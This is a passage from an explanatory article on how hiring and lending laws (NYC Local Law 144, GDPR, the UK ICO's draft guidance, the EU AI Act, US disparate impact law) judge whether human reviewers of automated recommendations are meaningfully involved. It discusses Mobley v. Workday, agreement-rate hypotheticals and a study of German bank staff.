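An earlier draft would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. Removing that wording mattered because a reviewer can analyse a file properly and still give the score more weight than anything else. The rules apply only to certain for-profit businesses, so they do not cover public universities or most private ones.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring tools based on how much weight employers give the output. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of covered tools, publish a summary and notify candidates. It applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

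A criterion's formal weight is a poor measure of its influence. Suppose an employer gives equal weight to a software score and three human ratings, all on a scale from 1 to 10. If each human rating varies by at most one point between candidates, a candidate who leads another by four points on the software score will always rank higher overall. The software score determines their order, but the employer can truthfully say that it gives the score no more weight than any other criterion.

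Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders could not tell whether the other employers had broken the law, used no such tool, or concluded that people kept enough discretion. Official checks have also been weak. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the city's review had found one.

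### Mobley v. Workday

American discrimination law can apply to a screening tool whether or not a human took part. Under disparate impact theory, an employer may be liable for a selection practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group if it cannot justify the practice. Later decisions by people do not necessarily remove that liability. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a written test had screened out a disproportionate share of Black candidates for promotion. The Supreme Court allowed their claim even though the employer ultimately promoted a larger share of Black candidates than white ones.

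*Mobley v. Workday* could extend this liability to the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023. He applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use its platform, and he alleges that its screening tools rejected him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). In the complaint, he says that one rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies the claims. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson says that Workday's tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control" of the process.

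No court has decided who is right. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. She accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleges, they had delegated screening out applicants to it. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants.

Her order of 22 June 2026 was largely procedural. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that she let claims under California's employment law and one plaintiff's disability claim go ahead, and dismissed a race claim that another plaintiff had added without permission. The same firm's podcast, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, stresses that this was not a final ruling on the merits. If the case reaches trial, the employers' records of who opened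 which applications could be important evidence about Workday's claim that the employers stayed in control.

### A recruiter who accepts 98% of recommendations

Suppose software recommends whether a recruiter should interview or reject each of 1,000 applicants. The recruiter has full authority to disagree and accepts 980 of the recommendations.

If a recruiter agrees with the software in 980 of 1,000 cases, the 98% agreement rate cannot show whether the recruiter was meaningfully involved. The recruiter may have read every file and corrected the software's 20 mistakes, or may have read nothing and clicked the wrong button 20 times.

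The rate limits how many mistakes the recruiter could have corrected. If other evidence shows that 100 recommendations were wrong, at least 80 of those mistakes went uncorrected. But that would not prove that the recruiter had failed to consider the files, because a person can read a file carefully and still misjudge it.

An overall rate can also hide the pattern that worried the UK regulator. Suppose the software recommended 100 applicants for interview and 900 for rejection. The recruiter reads the files of the 100, rejects 20 of those applicants, and approves all 900 rejections without reading those files. Overall agreement is again 98%, but it is 80% for the recommended applicants and 100% for the others. On the ICO's draft reading, the 900 rejections are solely automated.

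Each law leaves the employer, or its supplier, with something different to establish:

| Law | What matters besides the 98% rate |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether the recruiter genuinely assessed the cases, and perhaps whether the employer drew strongly on the supplier's score |
| UK Act, on the ICO's draft reading | Whether the recruiter understood the tool and considered every applicant before deciding |
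| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Whether the recruiter had the training, support and technical means to understand and override the tool |
| California's privacy rules | Whether the recruiter could interpret the output and analysed it with other relevant information |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Whether the output outweighed every other criterion or overruled other conclusions |
| US disparate impact law | Whether the screening disproportionately excluded a protected group without adequate justification |

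Several of these tests require the recruiter to have full authority, but that authority alone satisfies none of them. The entry for Article 22 is less certain than the others because the SCHUFA judgment concerned credit scores, and it is unclear how courts would apply it to a supplier of hiring software.

### Evidence a regulator could ask for

A regulator could start with the employer's existing records. If the recruiter approved 900 rejections in 90 minutes, each took six seconds on average, which is not enough time to read a CV. The software may also record which files the recruiter opened before deciding. These logs are better evidence of neglect than of care, since a file can stay open while the recruiter does something else.

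The recruiter's formal authority to override also needs to be checked against practice. The regulator could ask what happened after earlier overrides and whether the recruiter's targets left time to make any. An employer that requires written reasons only for overrides will have no explanation for the 980 acceptances, even though the ICO's draft tells organisations to record how a person was involved.

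To test whether the recommendations influenced the recruiter, the employer could hide them on 200 randomly chosen files until the recruiter had made a decision. If the recruiter still agreed with 97% of them, deference would explain little of the usual 98% agreement. If agreement fell to 70%, the estimated effect of seeing the recommendations would be about 28 percentage points, give or take six or seven. That would be strong evidence of influence but not necessarily of rubber-stamping, because a recruiter may have good reason to change their mind after seeing an accurate tool's recommendation.

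A more direct test would check whether the recruiter notices mistakes. The employer could mix in 50 invented applications whose recommendations plainly contradict the file, such as a rejection for lacking a licence that the CV lists. A recruiter who approved these recommendations at the usual rate would catch about one mistake. Because the applicants are invented, no real person would lose an interview because of the test.

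None of these laws explicitly requires such experiments or sets a maximum pass-through. But an employer that relies on human involvement to avoid a legal duty could reasonably offer the results as proof.

### People who handle what the system cannot

An override rate also leaves out cases in which staff take over from the system altogether. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) studied such cases in German consumer lending through a roundtable with 13 experts and interviews with 19, about half of whom worked for lenders. The banks' systems showed front-desk advisers a green light to approve a loan, a red light to reject it, or a yellow light if the result was unclear. A yellow light sent the application to a risk analyst, who could decide largely independently of the system.

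Staff could also bypass the system. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment would comfortably cover the gap, but the system classed him as having no income. Another bank employee recalled that staff had processed a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave.

Legal scholars had already listed nine roles for people in automated decisions, including correcting the system and providing resilience by taking over when it breaks down. Züger and colleagues add a role for handling special cases that the system was never built to represent. They also widen the resilience role to include cases that a working system hands to a person because its output is uncertain.

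Suppose a bank gets 1,000 applications. The system gives 850 of them a green or red light and 100 a yellow one, and staff handle the other 50 manually. If advisers follow 98% of the green and red lights, the records contain only 17 overrides, although people reached their own decision in 167 cases, counting the yellow and manual ones. But under the ICO's approach, careful work on those yellow and manual cases would not help an applicant whose red light an adviser had approved without thought.

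Front-desk advisers also help applicants enter their finances correctly, which can determine which light appears. The ICO's draft does not count data entry alone as meaningful involvement, and a clerk who only copies figures from a form decides nothing. But an adviser who notices that the form has no place for a severance payment may help the applicant more than a reviewer who later checks the score. If banks move applications online and remove the advisers, applicants will have to spot such problems themselves.

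The interviews also suggest that some staff would struggle to meet a legal test that required them to understand the system. Several people who worked closely with the systems called them AI, while managers explained that the systems followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. Züger and colleagues found that even experts sometimes greatly overestimated what the systems could do.

The study did not measure how often staff stepped in or whether their decisions turned out well. One adviser gave an example in which experience probably hurt a customer. The figures looked fine, but a colleague in the credit department opposed the loan because a past borrower in the same industry had defaulted.
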